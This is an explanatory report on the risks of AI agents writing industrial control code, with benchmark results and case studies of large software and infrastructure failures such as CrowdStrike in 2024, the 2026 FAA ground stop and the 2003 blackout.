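ABB, a Swiss company, describes itself as the market leader in distributed control systems, the networks of controllers that run power stations, refineries and other large plants. It is building Spec2Control into its commercial engineering tools. Siemens' agent handles many kinds of engineering work, whereas Spec2Control only turns a control narrative into a diagram of connected function blocks. The underlying model chooses blocks from a library, connects them, sets their parameters and adds some simple logic, but it doesn't write the blocks themselves, which leaves fewer ways for it to go wrong.

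Koziolek and colleagues at ABB tested it with GPT-5 on 65 sections from ten narratives. They report that it chose the right control strategy every time and made 98.6% of the connections those strategies needed. It also set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. In the other five, it invented a value or missed one that the narrative specified. A program with a wrong alarm value can run normally for years before a tank passes the level at which the alarm should have sounded.

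The library made for the test lacked some safety features, and the model sometimes improvised its own logic for them or left them out. The researchers compared the diagrams with reference versions but did not run them against a simulated plant. They used a language model to generate the narratives, and although engineers checked them, real narratives may be less consistent.

ABB's claim that the tool saves 94% to 96% of labour excludes the time needed to check that a diagram does what the customer asked. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that building a section by hand takes about 86 to 128 minutes, while correcting obvious errors in a generated one takes 5. Checking either one against the customer's request takes a median of 43 more minutes, which reduces the saving to between 63% and 72%. That is still large, but review now takes up 43 of the engineer's 48 minutes, so an engineer in a hurry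 can save much time only by cutting review.

ABB also tried the tool on commercial projects, including a desalination plant and the water supply for an offshore converter station on a power transmission link. Of the documented uses, these are the closest to a utility. The researchers report good results on simpler sections but don't say whether any of the generated logic later controlled either site.

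### What happened in simulated factories

Physical equipment takes time to respond, and a program that doesn't allow for this can fail. Suppose a PLC closes a gripper, waits 0.15 seconds and raises a lift. If the gripper takes anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20 seconds to close, the lift will sometimes rise without the part. The commands are in the right order, so someone inspecting the code or its outputs could easily miss the problem. A better program would wait for a sensor to confirm the grip.

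*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to find such errors. After every scan, a simulator works out how the program's outputs have moved the machines and parts, then calculates the sensor readings for the next scan. Half of the 100 tasks involve moving machinery, and half involve handling materials. Each task runs under several conditions, such as faster or slower equipment, for a total of 473 cases. The researchers based the tasks on 2,201 industrial project files and related documents, and four experienced engineers reviewed them.

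Six models each wrote three programs per task, with no tools and no chance to revise. A program completed a task if the simulated plant reached the required state in time and in a valid way. The simulator separately recorded safety violations, such as colliding parts, conflicting commands or movement without a required interlock (a condition that must hold before a machine may move).

| Model | Completed the task | Broke a safety rule | Failed or broke a rule after passing an earlier check |
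|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 16.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2% | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 21.1% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2% | 26.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3% | 27.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 26.5% | 87.7% |

The first column of percentages covers every case, while the other two cover only programs that passed the earlier check and therefore ran. Across the six models, about 41% of those cases ended in failure, a safety violation or both. About 6% of the runs that finished the job also broke a safety rule.

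GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of easy and medium cases but only 24.5% of hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment or space. On hard tasks that involved moving machinery, it broke a safety rule in 65% of the cases that ran.

The earlier check confirmed only that the program had the right format and used the right inputs and outputs, but programs that passed stricter checks also often failed. Kim and colleagues also tested four methods that let GPT-5.5 plan, compile, test or verify its work, and none was consistently better than a single attempt. With two of these methods, a compiler accepted nearly all the final programs, yet the accepted programs still failed in 40% and 44% of cases.

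Formal verification, which checks mathematically that a program has stated properties, did better when it finished. One method verified programs for 11 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without any safety violations. However, verification ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks, and the 11 may have been easier than average.

All three failures in that group came from one program, which had to release a part onto a receiver. A sensor signals when the receiver has the part, but the agent took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready. The program therefore waited for the signal before releasing the part, so the signal could never come. The agent had written the same mistake into the properties to be verified, so the program passed verification.

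Many of the failures would probably stop a machine without damaging it. In about 73% of all bad outcomes (2,429 cases), the program hadn't validly finished by the deadline. Doubling the time fixed only 45 of these cases, which suggests that most of the programs were stuck. A stuck program can still be dangerous if it controls a cooling pump, though in a sorting machine it is usually only a nuisance.

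These results don't show how often bad programs reach real plants. An engineer could run the same kind of simulation before commissioning and find many of the faults. The simulated machines were factory equipment, and nobody has compared their behaviour with measurements from real machines. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, may also do better than the six in the table.

### Testing code and knowing the plant

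*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must compile its code, run it with test inputs and repeat all its checks after every edit before it can report success. The researchers work for Midea, a Chinese manufacturer, and its robotics subsidiary KUKA.

The method was tested on 65 tasks adapted from Spec2Control's narratives, in which the new code had to work inside an existing project. Averaged over seven models, 89.4% of the programs compiled. Their outputs scored 52.2 out of 100 for how well they matched a reference program's outputs, compared with 31.4 for the best rival method. With GPT-5.5, every program compiled, but the score was only 65.4. The score excluded alarm outputs, so it is little evidence of whether the alarms worked.

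Running the code revealed mistakes that compiling could not. In one task, a refinery controller had to use a value of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The agent's draft compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. A test with low flow exposed the error, and the agent corrected it.

PLCWorld also tested this agent as one of four methods. It completed 55.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for a single attempt by the same model. That difference could be due to chance, and the agent had to be adapted to the benchmark. Among cases where the program had passed the agent's own checks, 42% still failed in the simulated plant.

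KUKA already uses the agent for real work. Tu and colleagues cite reports from internal projects of an average 45% reduction in development time. One engineer recalled finishing all the PLC programs for a customer in a single day before a holiday, with on-site commissioning still to come. Engineers still lead commissioning, but they now have to catch mistakes there in code that they may have had much less time to learn.

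Kersting and Benndorf looked at what an agent needs to know about a particular plant. They gave their agent the signal names, hardware configuration and existing programs of a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour, but they also had to explain where the discs were stored, which way the conveyor moved and what some signals meant. A decades-old waterworks might have no written record of such details.

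Their agent has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and loading it onto the controller. The engineer has to start each compilation and confirm each deployment. In their example, the engineer goes straight from a successful compilation to the real machine. That is reasonable for a machine that handles metal discs, but it would be reckless for a chemical reactor. They have not yet measured how well the agent performs.

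### Protection that works without the main controller

Plants with serious hazards usually have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, controller and means of shutting equipment down. In the water tank, a float switch at 95% could cut power to the pump whatever the PLC commanded. Mechanical limits, such as an overflow pipe or a relief valve, need no software. Operators can also stop the process or run it by hand, if they notice the problem in time.

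Separate protection is valuable because both layers rarely fail together. Suppose a plant has d dangerous control faults a year and its protection fails by chance in a fraction p of them. Suppose also that in a fraction c of the faults, the same mistake has disabled the protection. The expected number of accidents a year is then

d[c + (1 − c)p]

For example, suppose each plant has one dangerous control fault every ten years (d = 0.1) and p is 1%. If the two layers are fully independent, 1,000 plants would have about one accident a year in total. If 5% of control faults also disable the protection, they would have about six.

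An agent could create a link between the control program and the safety program by writing both from the same narrative. Some controllers run the two programs side by side, and engineers may write both with the same tool. Siemens says its agent meets industrial standards for safety, but doesn't say in its launch material whether the agent may edit safety programs.

Siemens' agent can write the control code, the tests and the operators' screens, so its mistakes can also mislead the people who are supposed to step in. Suppose a level sensor measures up to 10 metres, but the agent's code scales its signal to a maximum of 8. When the water is 9 metres deep, the PLC calculates 7.2, so it leaves the pump on. The operator's screen and any test based on the same wrong maximum also show 7.2. The float switch still works because it doesn't use that sensor or calculation.

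Even mechanical protection can depend on assumptions about the software. If engineers sized a relief valve for the flow from one pump, a new program that runs two pumps at once could overwhelm it, although the valve is unchanged and has no fault.

Templates could spread a weakness to many plants. Engineers sometimes bypass an interlock to test a machine during commissioning. If someone leaves the bypass in a project that later becomes a template, every plant built from it starts with that interlock switched off. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, lists bypassed safety processes among the main risks. It also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

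### Why plants differ and what makes them more alike

A single coding mistake is unlikely to shut down hundreds of plants in an hour, because a program written for one plant would usually not run in another without changes. Even two waterworks built by the same contractor can have different pumps, pipes, sensors and controllers, and many plants use old equipment with data formats that only one manufacturer supports. A cloud company, by contrast, may run the same program on thousands of nearly identical servers, as Microsoft did with its gateways.

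These differences also create more work for the developers of these agents. Koziolek and colleagues found that each of ABB's function libraries needed its own set of prompts, and ABB has different libraries for different industries and regions.

Control software varies less from plant to plant than the equipment suggests. About a dozen control strategies cover more than 95% of typical process control, according to a textbook that Koziolek and colleagues cite, and one large installation can contain hundreds of thousands of copies of function blocks. A fault in a popular block could therefore be present in power stations, refineries and waterworks alike. However, a block that many plants have used for years is probably safer than new logic that an agent writes for each plant.

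Vendors' templates make whole projects more alike. When Siemens' agent creates a project from a description, it follows the Siemens Automation Framework, the company's standard way of organising projects. This should help engineers find their way around an unfamiliar plant, but a bad default in the framework could appear in every project that follows it. As with other coding agents, one update could change the code the agent writes for many customers at once, but plants already running would keep their old programs until someone edited and reloaded them. Plants with the same fault would fail together only if they also shared a trigger, such as a date.

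Central engineering tools and remote updates would remove most of the remaining protection. If one team or agent can load new programs onto controllers at 200 pumping stations, a mistake can reach all of them as quickly as it would reach 200 cloud servers. Slow updates leave old flaws in industrial equipment for years, but they also prevent new mistakes from spreading this quickly. An operator could get some of the benefits of remote engineering with less risk by updating one station first and requiring someone on site to approve each of the others.

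### What official guidance covers

CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can be unreliable and invent information. They expect plants to use such models mainly in business systems, and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment.

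For AI that changes control logic while a plant is running, they recommend safety limits, independent sensor readings and points at which a person must intervene. Operators should try an AI system first on test equipment, then on a realistic setup with actual hardware, and only then in the plant. Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. To reduce the risk from outside connections, CISA prefers sending data out of the plant's network without giving an AI system permanent access to the network.

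Most of this advice concerns AI that operates alongside the plant. A coding agent may finish its work months before the plant starts, and the program it writes contains no AI. An operator keeping the recommended inventory of AI components might therefore omit that program, and switching off the AI would not fix any errors in it. The advice on testing and manual control would still help.

In April 2026, NSA (2026) announced further joint guidance on the risks of AI agents in critical infrastructure, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. This guidance isn't binding either. The EU's duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure will be binding, but they don't start until December 2027.

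None of these vendors, researchers or agencies reports a case of agent-written control code causing physical harm. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the commercial tools are new, vendors have little reason to publicise accidents, and investigators might record that a program was wrong without recording who or what wrote it.

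## The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 and the US flight stoppage of 2026

Hospitals and aircraft in flight can't simply stop when their software fails, as many factory machines can. Two accidents show how such services cope. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many in hospitals and airlines. In November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours because of a flood of data in its network. CrowdStrike did not attribute its failure to AI. US officials had seen no evidence that a rogue AI system caused the FAA's network problem, according to Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop*.

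### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where one error can crash the whole computer. Windows loads this part early in start-up so that the sensor can catch malicious programs that also start early.

CrowdStrike put each new version of the sensor through long testing and a Microsoft certification programme. Between versions, it sent out content files, which contain rules for recognising new kinds of attack. It treated these files as configuration data and did not release them in stages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a type of rule and the sensor's code:

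1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule that could examine 21 pieces of information about an event. The sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The test rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, which meant that any value would do, so the sensor never looked for one. The first rules that went to customers had the same wildcard.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. A program that checks new rules approved it, because that program also expected 21 values.
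4. The sensor looked for the 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

A bounds check would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested often made the same kind of error. CrowdStrike's safeguards also relied on the same wrong assumption as the rule they were supposed to check. This can also happen when an agent writes both a program and its tests.

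The defect had been on customers' machines for months, but the content file that triggered it reached them all at once. A staged rollout would probably have limited the damage, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of them and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft's gateway defect was much harder to catch this way, since it caused no trouble for three months. CrowdStrike now releases content files in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

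### Why the repair took so long

CrowdStrike sent out a corrected file 78 minutes after the faulty one, according to *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an unsigned account. By then, many computers were crashing every time they started, before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these computers in a limited mode, delete the faulty file and then restart the computer. Those with encrypted disks often also needed a recovery key.

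Repair time therefore depended on how many technicians an organisation had. If a hospital group had 5,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians, and each repair took 15 minutes, each technician would need 62.5 hours, or nearly eight working days. They could repair the most important machines first, but they would struggle to get help from neighbouring organisations with the same problem.

By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its previous level. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so almost all the machines were probably back online.

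Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024). Delta was preparing to seek damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, so it had a reason to estimate high. But the figure covers only one airline, and the failure also disrupted banks, government systems, factories and ports.

### What happened in hospitals

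*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *JAMA Network Open*) provides the best measurements of the effect on hospitals. The researchers had already built a system to detect ransomware attacks on US hospitals from outside, so they had data from the two weeks before the failure and the two weeks after.

They looked for disruption at hospitals that use Epic, a common system for patient records. About every three hours, they scanned the hospitals' internet addresses and counted how many responded. They recorded a disruption when the count differed from its two-week average by at least two standard deviations. About every two and a half hours, they also contacted the connection points through which outside programs request patient records.

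These methods detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. The researchers then tried to identify 1,098 services that had stopped responding:

| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 239 | Patient records, scans, fetal monitoring |
| Hospital operations | 169 | Staff schedules, networked printers |
| Research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
| Irrelevant or unidentified | 631 | Donation pages, test systems |

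Most disruptions were short. Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged, about 58% recovered within six hours and about 8% took more than 48 hours. The paper describes these as shares of services, but the numbers match the 553 hospitals. The record connections had a median downtime of 5.1 hours.

Some of these hospitals may have had unrelated problems that day. This makes little difference to the count of failed record connections, since the researchers counted 128 on 19 July and an average of six a day beforehand, but they give no such baseline for the address scans. The counts could also be too low, because the scans could easily miss systems in the cloud or behind a firewall, and the study leaves out hospitals that don't use Epic.

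More seriously, the study did not measure what happened to patients. A service that couldn't be reached from outside a hospital may still have worked inside it, and staff may have managed without it. Tully and colleagues cite evidence that medical errors become more likely when staff have to use backup procedures, but nobody has shown how many patients, if any, the CrowdStrike failure injured.

A count of deaths might not settle this. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found that five British hospitals had to divert emergency patients during the 2017 attack. It reports no increase in mortality, but describes mortality as a crude measure of harm. A week's delay to a cancer scan may harm a patient much later, or not at all.

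### How work in Arkansas disrupted 17 control centres

The FAA has 22 regional centres that direct aircraft between airports, mostly at high altitude. Controllers there talk to pilots and track aircraft through distant radio sites and radars, so they depend on a telecommunications network to carry the signals. The defence contractor L3Harris runs this network and was replacing its copper lines with optical fibre.

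On 21 October 2026, an L3Harris technician at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, tried to install a new device meant to translate between old and new parts of the network, but couldn't get it to work. The technician returned on the afternoon of Friday 13 November and again had trouble, because the main fibre line had an unnoticed fault. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress the technician "ultimately forced it through". The device then flooded the network through a backup copper line.

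Older equipment on the network became unstable as it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a rate that a modern network could easily handle. According to MeriTalk, the FAA also traced some of the traffic to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a similar device had been installed about three weeks earlier. The work in Arkansas seems to have triggered the problem in Texas.

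Radio and radar became unreliable at 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time, and the FAA stopped departures at 3:54 p.m., according to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*. The problem affected 17 of the 22 regional centres and several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from both sites. As a precaution, the FAA turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., 4 hours and 21 minutes after departures stopped.

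### Who was responsible

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) made the new device, which it sells under the Juniper name. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* and Burke's *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’* (2026) describe the different explanations that HPE, L3Harris and the government give for the flood.

| Party | Main cause | The new device |
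|---|---|---|
| FAA (Bedford) | A bad installation on a faulty fibre line, plus a design flaw in the network | Wrongly configured |
| Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | L3Harris set up the device so that messages circulated repeatedly | Sound |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the change to fibre made this worse | Not named as the router at fault |
| HPE | An unnecessary feature, multicasting, was on | Worked as L3Harris had configured it |

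Multicasting sends one message to many recipients. If devices keep passing such messages around a loop, a small amount of traffic can overwhelm a network.

The accounts disagree more about blame than about events. The flood may have required the unnecessary feature, the faulty fibre and the old routers together, in which case each party could be describing part of the cause. The parties also have interests to protect. L3Harris receives roughly $1 billion from the FAA to maintain the network, and Duffy wants Congress to provide $50 billion for new equipment and buildings.

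L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer to change its software. HPE replied that nobody had asked it for an update and that it didn't make the router, according to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). The request may have gone to Cisco, which made the older routers, but L3Harris hasn't named the manufacturer. On 2 December, Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's work and the FAA's supervision of it.

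The same kind of device had been installed in the network at least 68 times before without trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). But 68 installations are too few to rule out a rare fault. If one installation in 100 set off a flood, there would still be about an even chance of seeing none in 68. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, which at that rate would cause about 36 floods.

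### How 3,500 aircraft landed

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. Controllers guided them down safely, partly because the network never failed completely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and Duffy said that newer switches kept running while the old ones faltered (Pratidin Time's *US*). His claim supports his case for more funding, but it also matches the FAA's account of which equipment became unstable.

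Controllers also reduced the load on the systems that still worked. In *NATCA president outlines cause of disastrous airline ground stop* (Gruenberg, 2026), Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, described spreading aircraft out, keeping them on the ground and finding alternatives. With departures stopped, each landing left controllers with one fewer aircraft to guide, and fewer than 400 were still in the air when officials briefed reporters that evening. Passengers waiting in terminals did not add to the controllers' work, whereas at Microsoft, users' computers kept trying to connect and overloaded servers as soon as the servers restarted.

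An air traffic system therefore has a safe stopping state, a condition it can enter after a failure and stay in without hurting anyone. It reaches that state when all aircraft are parked at airports, but this can take hours, and an aircraft short of fuel can't wait for a repair. Until every aircraft has landed, the system needs to provide a reduced service with whatever equipment still works, which is called degraded operation. The FAA did this when it stopped ordinary departures but allowed medical, military and police flights.

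Running at reduced capacity during a failure requires some equipment that the fault can't disable. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* explains that the flood did not affect the collision-avoidance system carried by many airliners, because it exchanges signals directly with other aircraft. In *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights*, Chokshi lists other ways to reach pilots, including text messages, satellite links and coloured lights from a control tower. Controllers did not need all of these on 13 November.

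Some backups were less independent than they looked. Controllers reported intermittent trouble on both primary and backup lines, and Bedford said the flood travelled over a backup copper line. A second line protects against a cut cable, but not against bad traffic that can reach both lines.

People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can stop safely. Here the signs were obvious, because radios cut out and radar data became inconsistent. If a fault had shown every aircraft in a believable but wrong position, controllers might have kept directing traffic. Philip Huff, a computer scientist, made a similar point about the FAA failure of January 2023, saying in THV11's *Clinton National Airport still seeing delays after nationwide ground stop* that the worst case would be to continue flying with the safety systems off.

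Stopping flights was the safe choice, but the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers and contributed to over 18,000 cancellations in three days, according to Travel Noire (2026). Airlines needed the weekend to get aircraft and crews back to the right airports. None of the accounts reports an injury.

### When stopping is dangerous

The two failures spread in different ways, which affected how hard they were to repair.

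| | CrowdStrike | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| How it reached so many places | The same file went to millions of machines | Traffic from two sites flooded a shared network |
| Repair | Work on each crashed machine | Blocking two sites |
| Time to recover | Hours for most affected hospitals, days for some | Over four hours, then a weekend of disrupted schedules |
| Fallback | Paper records and postponed operations | Remaining radio and radar, with departures stopped |
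| Harm to people | Delayed care, with no count of injuries | No reported injuries |

The FAA's fault was easier to remove than CrowdStrike's because it had only two known sources. CrowdStrike corrected its file in little more than an hour, but that didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Similarly, copies of an agent's mistake can remain after someone corrects the original.

A hospital can postpone a knee operation, but not treatment for a heart attack. If its emergency department can't cope, ambulances can go to other hospitals, provided those are working. Suppose a city has five hospitals, each with a 34% chance of disruption. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are disrupted at once is less than 0.5%. If they all use the same software and receive the same update, that chance could be close to 34%.

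Real hospitals are not independent in this way. Tully and colleagues found unresponsive record connections belonging to only 52 organisations, but those organisations ran 299 hospitals. A patient transferred between hospitals in the same group might well have arrived at one with the same fault.

Some other services have no safe way to stop completely:

- **Emergency call centres** have to answer calls and send help, even if staff write addresses on paper.
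- **Intensive care units** need working ventilators, drug pumps and monitors, or enough staff to take over from them.
- **Electricity and water suppliers** can cut off some customers for a while, but a long general stoppage endangers people in their homes.
- **Nuclear reactors and some chemical reactors** still need cooling after the main reaction stops.

These services need fallbacks that do not depend on the failed software and can last until the repair is finished. CrowdStrike's failure was short by the standards of hospital emergencies. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an average of more than 24 days on backup procedures when a cyberattack forces hospitals onto them. Cyberattacks probably last longer partly because attackers may encrypt or destroy data, which the faulty CrowdStrike file did not do. Staff who can manage with paper records for six hours may not be able to do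 so safely for three weeks, when they have new patients whose histories they have never seen and more and more test results to match by hand.

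## Software failures that cut power or ruined equipment

Hospitals can work on paper when their computers fail, but they still need electricity. In August 2003, a software fault helped cause a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The blackout is probably the closest accidental precedent for a coding mistake that causes large-scale physical harm. The best-documented failures that wiped thousands of computers or ruined equipment were deliberate attacks. These show how long repairs take, but an accident might not do the same damage.

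### The alarm fault behind the 2003 blackout

Grid operators can't watch every power line at once, so they rely on software that alerts them when something changes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how this software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio:

1. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program got stuck while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it and no more alarms appeared. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn operators that the alarms had stopped.
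2. At 14:41, the server running the program failed. Its software moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stuck, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.
3. At 15:08, technicians finished restarting the main server. Their checks showed every program running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked.
4. At 15:42, an operator told the technicians that the alarms weren't working. They discussed a full restart but decided against it, because the grid was already in trouble and a restart would have left the operators with even less information for a while.

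Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines had short-circuited against trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. They failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, although none was carrying more power than its emergency limit. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

People outside FirstEnergy could have noticed the danger. A neighbouring utility had phoned at 14:32 to report that a line between the two companies had briefly switched off, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and dismissed the report. The regional organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid couldn't produce a usable analysis until 15:41 because its computer model didn't include an outage on another utility's line.

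Just before 16:06, another overloaded line shut off and the failure spread beyond Ohio. Within about six minutes, the grid had split into pieces and more than 500 generators at some 265 power plants had shut down.

The task force blames four groups of causes: FirstEnergy poorly understood its system's weaknesses, its operators didn't know what was happening, trees contributed to the failure, and the regional organisations gave inadequate support. The alarm fault belongs to the second group and would not have caused a blackout by itself. Just before the first of the three lines failed, the grid could have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 components. After the second failed, operators could relieve the overload only by cutting off a substantial number of customers around Cleveland. Working alarms would have given them a chance to do this, though FirstEnergy was poorly prepared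 for it.

Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's economic output was 0.7% lower that August.

Many generators shut down because protective devices disconnected them from a grid that could have damaged them. Some devices acted too early, which made the blackout larger. But a generator that has shut down safely can start again, which probably helps explain why the repair took days rather than months.

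### Deaths after a blackout

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites an estimate that the 2003 blackout raised accidental deaths by about 122% and other deaths by 25%. The 122% increase may represent few people, since accidents cause a small share of deaths on an ordinary day.

Spain has more detailed figures for the blackout of 28 April 2025. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* estimates 84 excess deaths the next day and 83 the day after, about 7% more than expected. The 95% confidence interval for each day is wide, at roughly 22 to 145. On the day of the blackout, there were 20 fewer deaths than expected, possibly because some were recorded late. Subtracting these leaves about 147 excess deaths over the three days.

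Officials had confirmed only seven deaths. The other study suggests that most of the rest were indirect, for example because emergency care came late or people with chronic illnesses missed treatment.

If the estimate is roughly right, the blackout killed more than the 50 people in SB 53's casualty threshold. A blackout can therefore do permanent harm on that scale even when the power comes back, as it did in Spain. Counting only damaged equipment or first-day deaths would miss this harm.

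### Maersk: rebuilding from one surviving copy

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya hit the Danish shipping group Maersk. Maersk was one of about 7,000 companies attacked because they did business with Ukraine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). Computer Weekly reports that Maersk lost 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of its 6,200 servers and around 1,000 of its 1,200 applications. Most of the hardware probably survived, since later accounts describe reinstalling its software.

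Microsoft found a way to decrypt the affected machines, but it would have required separate work on each one, so Maersk rebuilt its Windows systems instead. Maersk could restore data from backups because its Linux, mainframe and storage systems were unaffected.

The backups were not enough to restore Active Directory, the Windows service that records who may use which systems. Maersk kept copies of it on about 150 servers that constantly updated one another, so any of them could replace the others. Nobody had planned for losing them all at once (Bekker, 2018). One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected its server before the attack. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* places that copy in Lagos instead, and reports that Maersk took nine days to restore the service, a job its head of security thought should take 24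 hours.

Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. This is hard to reconcile with Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, in which Adam Banks, who led Maersk's technology, describes building 2,000 laptops between the fourth and ninth days. Maersk may have restored its most important systems within the ten days and many ordinary PCs later.

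Maersk kept shipping goods almost entirely without IT, and its volume fell by only 20%, according to Supply Chain Dive. The attack cost it at least $250 million.

### Viasat: modems that needed a visit

On 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network that serves much of Europe. They overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days.

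Viasat repaired some modems with an update sent over the satellite link. Others couldn't be fixed quickly this way, and by 30 March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to its distributors. The electronics in the old modems were undamaged and a factory reset would have restored them, but Viasat considered replacement the most efficient way to get customers back online.

The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, according to Evwind. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* describes how Enercon replaced modems at the turbines, while some wind farms switched to mobile networks.

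Just over half of the turbines were back online by 22 March, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that the share had passed 95% by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack. Viasat stabilised its network in days, but Enercon's technicians had to work through more than a thousand wind farms. If the turbines had needed the satellite link to run, more than 10 gigawatts of generating capacity might have been unavailable for much of that time.

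### Poland: damaged controllers and a stopped turbine

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell, attackers damaged equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, adds that the grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped.

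According to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*, engineers developed a process for repairing the communications controllers, but some devices were too badly damaged to restore on site.

The attackers also tried to wipe computers at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports a minister's remark that almost 500,000 people had come "very close" to a blackout. The minister may have meant this attack.

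Attackers did disrupt a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that they stopped its controllers at about 7 a.m. and set passwords to lock the operators out. This shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. They started these repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network.

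The stoppage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. One controller, which the attackers had used to enter the plant's network, never worked again. CERT Polska doesn't say how long repairs took at the 30 wind and solar farms.

### Why equipment is harder to replace than data

Maersk rebuilt its directory service for the whole company from one surviving copy, because people can copy data as many times as they need. But every ruined device needs its own repair or replacement, and someone often has to travel to do the work.

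How long replacement takes depends mostly on what was ruined. Viasat's modems were mass-produced, so the company could ship tens of thousands within five weeks. Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power plants, long-distance lines and cities, are much harder to replace. Manufacturers build most of them to order for a particular site. In recent years, buyers have commonly waited two years or more, and up to four for some of the largest.

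Utilities can prepare for failures that happen one at a time. Suppose a region has 500 large transformers that last about 50 years each, so about ten fail every year. If a replacement takes three years to arrive, about 30 will be on order at any time. A shared stock of 40 compatible spares would almost always be enough, since about 30 would typically be in use.

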